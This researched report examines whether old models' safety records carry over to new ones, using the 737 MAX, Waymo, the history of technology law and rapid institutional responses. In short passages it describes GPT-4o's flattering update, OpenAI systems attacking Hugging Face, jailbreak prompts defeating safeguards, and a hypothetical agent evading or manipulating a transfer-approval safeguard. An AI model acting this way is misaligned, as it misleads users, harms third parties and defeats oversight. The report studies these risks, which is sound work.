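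Littlewood and Strigini accept that experience with similar products has some value, and that a series of small changes can build trust if each version stays in use long enough to produce a convincing record. But they say nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Strengthening one part of a bridge can shift the load to a weaker part, and a small change in software can have equally unexpected effects elsewhere.

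### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows that a predecessor's safety record can be misleading. Boeing certified it as an amended version of the 737, which regulators had first approved in 1967, and told airlines that pilots of the previous version would need no simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the regulator's agreement.

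In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. US regulators then estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, but they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

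The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then. For every million flights, the previous version of the 737 has had about 0.08 crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed people on board, according to Boeing's statistics. At that rate, the chance of two or more such crashes in half a million flights would have been less than one in a thousand. The older record was good evidence about the parts that Boeing had kept, but not evidence about MCAS.

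Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down. The US regulator let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. Boeing's figures imply about 7 million MAX flights since then, with no crash of this kind through 2025. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 per million flights. The redesigned MAX would need about 37 million flights without such a crash to show that its rate is as low as its predecessor's. Airbus' statistics group the MAX with the older 737s in the third generation, so the third-generation rate of 0.14 doesn't separate the MAX's record from theirs.

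### Waymo's record

The closest AI equivalent to an airliner's record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By its own count, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries per mile.

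Waymo's advantage on injuries is too large to be due to chance, and its cars have driven well over the 161 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example. The comparison is still imperfect. Waymo adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but not for the time of day. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. These weaknesses could hardly account for an 82 percent difference. But at the national death rate Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so we can't yet conclude much about deaths alone.

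Waymo approves each software release separately but adds together the miles from all of them, so the total is evidence about a series of versions. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers both after about 170 million miles and after 220 million. If the human rate stayed about the same, the reduction over the miles between those two reports must also have been close to 82 percent. That is good evidence that Waymo's process for approving updates has worked so far.

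A bad update could still go unnoticed in the combined figure. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes for 5 million miles before Waymo replaced it. It would cause three or four extra crashes, and the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Waymo could probably notice the doubling within about a month. It drives around 4 million miles a week, so four weeks would bring about 21 injury crashes instead of 11. But serious crashes have happened only about once every 90 million miles, or about twice a year at this pace. If an update doubled their rate, Waymo might not be able to tell from the count alone for years.

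Waymo's safety has carried over to some new settings. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as arguing that its performance held up despite substantial changes in its operating environment, including the addition of airports. The company reports 87 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, one of its newer cities.

Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways, which its comparison with human drivers excludes. California barred the cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported. Carscoops reported the same month that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on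 one day, one of which had no fix yet. The incidents are consistent with the cars' record on city streets, but they show that the record was weak evidence of how the cars would handle a closed freeway.

### What carries over between frontier models

Waymo has advantages that developers of frontier models lack. It can count failures per mile, its cars all do the same job, and a crash is easy to recognise. People use a language model for thousands of different tasks, and a wrong answer may look just like a right one. Developers also replace their top models every two or three months. They can still use some of what they learned about the old model, but they have to repeat some of the measurements on the new one.

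| Evidence from the old model | Value for the new model |
|---|---|
| Test suites | staff can rerun them immediately, though they cover only failures that somebody anticipated |
| Monitoring software | it keeps working, but may miss new kinds of failure |
| Incident reports | they show testers where to look |
| Staff knowledge | it helps people choose tests and interpret the results |
| Measured failure rates | they may be wrong for the new model until someone repeats the measurement |
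| Known weaknesses | some may be gone, and the list won't include new ones |

Measuring a failure rate again can take a lot of work. Suppose an old model gave dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations about health. To show that its successor is no worse, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 conversations and find no dangerous advice. A popular chatbot could supply that many conversations quickly, but a doctor who spent one minute on each would need 5,000 hours. Another AI model could check them much faster, but then someone would have to measure how often that model makes mistakes, and measure again whenever its developer replaced it.

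Failure rates are also less informative when people are trying to cause the failure. Valves don't jam more often because someone has discovered that they can, but a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards can spread online within hours. A model could behave well in a million ordinary conversations and still fail every time someone uses that prompt.

A developer might argue that its previous models were safe, so the next one probably will be too. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is

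(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten safe models, the chance that the next one is safe would be 11/12, or about 92 percent. That is far too low if a failure could be catastrophic. The assumption of complete ignorance is probably too pessimistic, since developers also test each model. But the formula is too optimistic in assuming that the next model is one more attempt at the same task, because a more capable model may be able to do dangerous things that none of the first ten could.

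Developers could keep some safeguards the same while they replace the model. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple systems. For example, a company could require a person's approval before any AI agent transfers money, and enforce this with ordinary software that the agent can't alter. The software's track record would remain useful when the company changed the agent. The company would still need to test the safeguard again, because a more capable agent might find a way around it or be better at persuading people to approve a bad transfer.

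### Whether fast replacement means fast correction

AI companies can reasonably reply that frequent replacement makes products safer, because they can correct a fault in days. Regulators took eleven years after the first 737 rudder crash to order a redesign. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it.

OpenAI's account of the episode only partly supports this reply. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI's experience with earlier versions had not prevented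 the fault.

OpenAI could act quickly because users noticed the fault at once, and because it could still go back to the previous version of GPT-4o, whose behavior it knew. This is a reason to keep a stable version available as well as to be able to make changes quickly.

OpenAI also applied a lesson from the episode to a later model. It said it would add flattery to the checks that could block a release. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. Replacing the model therefore brought a further improvement, although it took more than three months and OpenAI ran the test itself.

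A company can't correct a fault this way if nobody notices it for a year. By then the company may have retired the last version without the fault, and several later models may have inherited it.

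## How long law took to adapt to cars, radio, the internet and AI

Connecticut limited cars to 12 miles an hour in towns in 1901, seven years before Ford began selling the Model T. But the United States had no national safety standards for the design of ordinary cars until the late 1960s, nearly sixty years after the Model T. How long law took to adapt to cars therefore depends on which law we count.

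The table gives the dates of four events for each technology: the first mass-market product, the first rule any government wrote for it, the first national statute, and the first national safety or conduct standard that a regulator could enforce against companies. The dates for rules and statutes are when they were adopted, and those for standards are when they took effect. The European Union (EU) counts as a nation here.

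| Technology | Mass-market product | First specific rule | First national statute | First enforceable national standard | Years from product to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | 1908, Model T | 1901, Connecticut speed limit | 1919, car theft | 1968, design of new cars | 59 |
| Radio, US | 1920, regular broadcasts | 1910, radio on ships | 1910 | 1927, control of frequencies | 6 |
| Internet, US | 1995, commercial traffic | 1996 | 1996, Communications Decency Act | 2000, children's privacy | 5 |
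| Social media, EU | 2004, Facebook | 2017, German law on illegal posts | 2022, Digital Services Act | 2023, largest platforms | 19 |
| AI, EU | 2022, ChatGPT | 2024, AI Act | 2024, AI Act | 2026, general-purpose models | 3.7 |
| AI, US | 2022, ChatGPT | by 2020, Illinois law on AI in job interviews | 2025, intimate images, including AI-made ones | none for frontier models | over 4 so far |

### Cars

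The first car laws governed drivers. New York began registering cars in 1901. Massachusetts and Missouri required driving licences from 1903, but South Dakota did not until 1954. Rhode Island added a driving test in 1908. Congress made it a federal crime to take a stolen car across state lines in 1919 and authorised safety rules for interstate buses and lorries in 1935, but it left the design of private cars to their makers.

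Courts held carmakers liable earlier. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and manufacturers then usually owed a duty of care only to their own customers, in this case the dealer. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court ruled that a company whose product is likely to injure people if carelessly made also owes that duty to the people it can expect to use the product. Buick was liable even though another firm had made the wheel, because Buick could have found the fault by inspecting it.

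The new rule spread slowly, and Massachusetts courts did not accept it until 1946. Victims also had to show that the maker had been careless. In 1966, a federal appeals court held that General Motors had no duty to design a car that protected people in a crash. Another appeals court held the opposite in 1968, in a case about a steering column that injured the driver in a head-on collision. That ruling came sixty years after the Model T, whereas liability for a broken wheel had come within eight years.

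Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* argued in 1965 that carmakers knew how to make crashes less deadly and chose not to. General Motors had detectives follow him, and its president apologised to a Senate committee in March 1966. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law that September and finally let a federal agency set standards for new cars. Most of the first standards took effect on January 1, 1968, and covered parts such as seat belts, brakes, windscreens and steering columns.

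Deaths per mile fell almost as fast before the Act as after it. The rate fell by 3.2 percent a year from 1921 to 1966, from 24.1 to 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and by 3.5 percent a year from 1966 to 2011, when it reached 1.1. Better roads and medical care helped in both periods. The rate had risen by 12 percent in the five years before 1966 and started falling again straight afterwards, which is the best sign that the law mattered.

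The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives overall, because people in safer cars took more risks. Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency later estimated that safety equipment saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Some of the credit belongs to carmakers who fitted equipment before they had to, and to states that passed laws from 1984 on requiring people to wear belts. Even so, it is hard to believe that the standards saved no lives overall.

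### Radio

The United States had a federal radio law ten years before there were many broadcasts to listen to. In 1910 Congress required large passenger ships to carry radio. The Radio Act of 1912, which Congress passed four months after the Titanic sank, required a licence for every transmitter, but the Secretary of Commerce had no power to refuse one.

This became a problem once regular commercial broadcasting began in 1920. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, assigned wavelengths and hours, relying largely on cooperation from the stations. He gave a Chicago station owned by the radio maker Zenith two hours a week. Zenith moved the station to a frequency that the United States had agreed to leave to Canada, and the government prosecuted. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that the 1912 Act gave Hoover no power to stop it. The Justice Department agreed in July, and Hoover gave up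 assigning frequencies. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven months, using whatever frequencies they liked.

Congress passed a new Radio Act in February 1927, ten months after the ruling. The Act created the Federal Radio Commission, which could refuse licences and decide each station's frequency, power and hours. The Communications Act of 1934 gave these powers to the Federal Communications Commission, along with control of interstate telephone and telegraph services.

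Congress passed a law on radio interference in ten months, but it set no national standard for car design while crashes were killing more than 20,000 Americans a year. Listeners heard the interference the same evening, and nobody doubted its cause. It also drove away broadcasters' audience, so the industry itself asked Congress to step in. Crash victims were scattered across the country, people could usually blame a driver, and carmakers expected to pay for any new standards.

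Courts might have solved the problem without a new agency. In November 1926 an Illinois court ordered a station to move away from the frequency of its established rival, WGN, much as it might have settled a dispute over land. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that property rights could have determined who used which frequency. Congress passed its Act three months after the Illinois decision, so nobody found out whether courts could have settled such disputes nationwide.

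### The internet

Congress also moved quickly on the internet, but much of what it passed protected companies. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck down that part in 1997. Section 230 of the act survived, and it shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protected sites from copyright damages if they removed infringing material when told about it. Another 1998 law required websites to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing rules under it in April 2000. The five years in the table end with those rules, which set an enforceable standard but only for children's data.

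European law came later and went further. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, and it took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. It replaced a 1995 privacy directive, so Europeans had some protection from the start. The Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, took just over three years to go from proposal in December 2020 to full application in February 2024. The Commission imposed the first fine under the act, €120 million on the social network X, in December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook launched.

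### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why early and late laws both tend to go wrong. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Congress wrote Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed and couldn't have known what it would protect. Lawmakers who want to change the law now have to deal with some of the world's largest companies, whose business depends on it. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse where possible.

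AI weakens the second half of the dilemma in one respect, because a company can change its model within days. The dilemma still applies to whatever people have built around the model. A publisher that has dismissed its translators, for example, can't easily go back to human translation. It also applies to open-weight models, because nobody can recall them from the computers of everyone who downloaded them.

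In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant described a different difficulty, the pacing problem. Lawmakers write rules for a technology as it stands, so the rules go out of date as it changes. The legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have also become slower. Marchant's problem depends on technology changing faster than the law, while Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if technology changed slowly.

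Thresholds in AI law are a good example. California's law on frontier models, described below, covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose the computing needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated. A developer could then match a model at the threshold with a tenth of the computing after

8.4 × log₂ 10 ≈ 28 months

and the law would not cover the new model. The true time could be much longer, since efficiency gains seem to depend on scale. Lawmakers also saw the problem coming. California told a state department to review its definitions every year, and the European Commission can change the AI Act's lower threshold of 10²⁵ without a new statute.

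### The EU AI Act

AI technology changed what the EU's AI Act needed to cover while lawmakers were still writing it. The European Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, such as screening job applicants. Governments and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable.

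The dates below come from that note and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The last column counts the top general-purpose models released by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since the proposal. The count uses the list from the earlier comparison with cars and drugs, plus GPT-3.5 from 2022.

| Date | Event | Top models since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | the Act enters into force | 12 |
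| February 2, 2025 | bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 14 |
| August 2, 2025 | duties for developers of general-purpose models | 19 |
| August 2, 2026 | enforcement of those duties; chatbots must identify themselves as AI | 35 |
| December 2, 2026 | ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | 40 |
| December 2, 2027 (was August 2026) | rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | about 55 at the 2026 pace |
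| August 2, 2028 (was August 2027) | rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | about 65 at the 2026 pace |

The three companies released 14 top models before the Act's first binding duties applied and 19 before any duties applied to the models themselves. Counting only whole-number versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini reduces the 19 to seven.

For the first year, the EU's AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models, but it held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It can now demand access to a model, fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover, or have a model withdrawn, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

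Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). They will have retired most of those models by then, so the grace period suits AI models less well than it would suit cars, which stay on the road for years.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because preparations were late. Companies can show that they comply by following technical standards, which the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August, and had published only one standard by October 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, also cites delays in setting up national authorities. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, nine days before the old deadline for high-risk uses.

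The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that delaying them gives the EU more time without fixing this. People who want stricter rules have the opposite reason to object, since the rules take effect last for the uses most likely to leave someone without a job or a loan. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin will also be exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly. That exemption may not last long for a company that constantly updates its product.

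The same regulation shows that the EU can legislate fast. The European Commission proposed it in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on November 19, 2025, and it was published eight months later. The original Act took 39 months. Parliament and governments also used the regulation to add the ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok created such images of real people in large numbers around the start of 2026. The ban applied within a year. As with radio interference, victims could recognise the harm at once and nobody doubted the cause.

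China was faster still. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect on August 15, 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch. Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public two weeks later, after getting official approval.

### State and federal law in the United States

California passed the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act a year later. Since January 2026, the act has required large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.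 It is similar to California's law but requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws mainly require developers to disclose and follow their own safety plans, and neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

Congress has passed one law that deals directly with AI-made content, and here too lawmakers started with the harm that was easiest to see. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

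Federal bills on frontier models have made less progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by September 2026 but none had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

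| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | no binding federal safety standards; independent organisations check models |
| MONITOR Act | developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, and liability for models' unintended actions |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, would start only after 18 months. At the 2026 pace, each major company would release about seven new top models in that time. For now, federal oversight of frontier models depends largely on voluntary pledges. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes one such pledge, in which six companies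 promised to hire outside auditors.

### Laws that already applied

Counting only laws written for a technology leaves out the many general laws that also apply to it. Negligence, fraud, copyright and privacy law applied to ChatGPT from its release, just as negligence law applied to Buick before Congress had passed any law about cars. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that authors had brought under a 1976 copyright statute.

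In 2026 the FTC used its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which it has had since 1938, to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, so Congress didn't need to pass a new law first. The FTC began the inquiry in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

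A general power can still be a poor substitute for a specific one. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and it can't require safety tests before a release. It also has to show that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, a standard that may not cover a model that helps someone attack a third party.

Existing general law quickly changed ChatGPT in Italy, but after three years there was no final ruling on whether OpenAI had broken that law. Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, four months after launch, and OpenAI changed its service to get the restriction lifted about four weeks later. The regulator fined the company €15 million in late 2024. A Rome court annulled the fine, which PPC Land describes as the only GDPR fine imposed on a generative AI launch, on March 18, 2026. The court decided that Italy had no jurisdiction,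 without examining the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

### Slower than earlier law, or only slower than AI

Law has taken no longer to adapt to AI, in years, than it took for cars, radio or the internet. The EU had enforceable rules for general-purpose models 3.7 years after ChatGPT's launch. The United States took five years to get its first enforceable national standard for the internet, six for radio and 59 for cars. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start about five and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, close to the US times for the internet and radio. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will take 6.6 years from proposal to application, about as long as the GDPR and twice as long as the Digital Services Act.

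The comparison looks worse for the United States if we count users instead of years. About a quarter of American homes had a radio when Congress passed the 1927 Act, and a little over 40 percent of Americans were online when the children's privacy rule took effect. By mid-2026, 62 percent of working-age adults used generative AI, and there was still no national standard for frontier models. Only cars had spread further before getting a national standard, with about four in five households owning one by 1968. The EU did better, since about a third of its people used generative AI in 2025, the year before enforcement began.

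AI law is slow mainly relative to how fast AI changes. The 1927 Act regulated radio frequencies, which stations still needed after transmitters improved. The duty of care from *MacPherson* applied to every later Buick without amendment. Much of the AI Act will also still apply when models change, because it regulates uses of AI, such as hiring, regardless of which software the employer runs. The parts most exposed to the pacing problem are those that depend on measurements of the models themselves, such as computing thresholds and testing standards.

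## When institutions adapted quickly, and what made it possible

American cars had no national safety standards until 59 years after the Model T, but some institutions have dealt with a new danger in months. In most of the cases below, the quick response followed years of work that few people had noticed.

| Case | Quick part | Time | Earlier preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | published virus sequence to British authorisation | under 11 months | about 30 years of mRNA research |
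| RECOVERY trial | first patient to answer on dexamethasone | 3 months | large, simple hospital trials since the 1980s |
| Ozone layer | report of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 11 years of research on the gases responsible |
| Recombinant DNA | public call for a pause to US guidelines | 23 months | existing methods for handling dangerous microbes |
| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | president's announcement to first injections | 6 months | decades of making flu vaccines |

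### COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design, and they gave the first volunteer a dose on March 16. Pfizer and BioNTech started human trials later but finished first. Britain authorised their vaccine on December 2 and the United States on December 11.

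Both vaccines use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the virus's surface. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to make mRNA provoke less inflammation. Scientists studying SARS and MERS, which are caused by related viruses, had also learned how to hold the spike in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020, Covid-19 vaccine developers overlapped the stages. Some animal tests ran alongside the first human trials, regulators reviewed data as they arrived, and factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, its maker would have thrown the doses away, so overlapping the stages mostly risked money. Governments bore much of that risk. The United States committed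 about $2.5 billion to Moderna for development and the first 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own development but had a $1.95 billion US order that depended on authorisation.

Regulators still required large randomised trials. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 8 vaccinated people and 162 who got a placebo fell ill with COVID-19, so the vaccine prevented 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162). The US regulator also wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the participants. The trial could not detect very rare harms. By the rule of three, a side effect that appeared in none of 22,000 vaccinated people could still affect up to about 1 in 7,000. Doctors noticed a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, only in 2021.

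The trial was quick partly because infections were so common that it took less than four months to collect 170 cases. A trial for a disease that takes ten years to appear could not have been as quick, however well funded.

### The RECOVERY trial

The RECOVERY trial tested treatments for COVID-19 patients in British hospitals. Its leaders, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University, enrolled the first patient on March 19, 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. On June 16 they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for about sixty years, saved lives.

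The protocol required very little work from busy staff. A doctor or nurse got the patient's consent and entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care or to usual care plus a treatment. Researchers could get most of the data on the main outcome, death within 28 days, from existing health records. More than 11,000 patients in 176 hospitals enrolled in less than three months.

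Among patients on ventilators, 29.3 percent of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 41.4 percent of those not given it. The drug also helped patients on oxygen alone, but not those who needed neither oxygen nor a ventilator. Across all patients, 22.9 percent died with the drug and 25.7 percent without it. In a trial with 200 people in each group, that would mean about six fewer deaths with the drug on average. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about nine, so a trial that size probably wouldn't have shown whether the drug worked. Many hospitals elsewhere ran trials that were too small. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration later found that only about 5 percent of the treatment groups in COVID-19 trials were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer.

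Britain could run one big trial because Oxford researchers had done similar ones on heart attacks since the 1980s, and the National Health Service already employed research staff in its hospitals. The country's chief medical officers also urged doctors to enrol patients instead of trying unproven drugs outside a trial.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. They could detect the decline because the station had measured ozone since 1957.

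In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. They signed before scientists had published the aircraft measurements that linked Antarctic ozone loss directly to chlorine.

Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had a common unit for comparing chemicals, ozone depletion potential. A kilogram of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a kilogram of CFC-113 as 0.8, so a country that uses 100 tonnes of the first and 50 of the second has a total of 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 140. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, so a company gained little by moving its factory to one of them.

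The cuts in the 1987 Montreal Protocol were too small, but the treaty requires experts to review the science at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote that binds everyone, without each country having to ratify a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date up to 1996 for rich countries.

### Recombinant DNA

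By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, one of which put DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The NIH set up an advisory committee that October.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and to use bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the lab. In June 1976, NIH turned this approach into binding guidelines for the research it funded, and it loosened them from 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated.

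Nobody could measure the risk in 1975, so the scientists relied on judgement. They could still agree because few laboratories did this work and most American ones depended on NIH funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and the meeting set aside biological weapons and broader ethical questions. The feared accidents never happened, but we can't tell whether the precautions prevented them or were unnecessary.

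### Swine flu in 1976

A new flu virus infected up to 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, early in 1976 and killed one. On March 24 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccinations began on October 1, and about 45 million people received one. The virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme on December 16.

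The trials had included several thousand people, but ruling out a risk of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 people without a case. Doctors noticed the paralysis within weeks of the launch, so monitoring worked well. Officials had made a more serious mistake earlier, when they made a single decision to produce the vaccine and use it, which Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised in their 1978 review for the government. Officials could have stockpiled the doses and waited to see whether the virus spread.

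Much like the successes, the swine flu programme had experienced agencies, few manufacturers and $135 million from Congress, but it had no planned point at which officials would reconsider. These conditions therefore let institutions act quickly but don't ensure that they make the right decision. The successes are also a handful of cases chosen because they were fast, so they can suggest which conditions help but can't prove that any one is necessary.

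### The dispute over a yardstick for AI

AI companies are still arguing about what to measure. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

loss = −average of ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code, or a perplexity of about 2.7.

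Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike the computing thresholds in current law, a limit on perplexity would still apply to a stronger model whose developer had found a more efficient way to train it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing the company's own figures. Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures, but objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss covers only the first stage of training, so a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards.

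Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity and found that their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts we can assume the same holds for closed models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies facing a cap would probably also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make the slowdown smaller.

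Perplexity would therefore be much less useful for setting limits than the unit in the Montreal Protocol. Officials could count tonnes of CFCs, and chemists could estimate how much ozone each tonne would destroy, but nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous. Companies would also need to test their models on the same text for their scores to be comparable, and OpenAI keeps its source code private.

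### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders check their work from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that tests of a finished model come too late for problems that arise earlier in development. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

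In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions.

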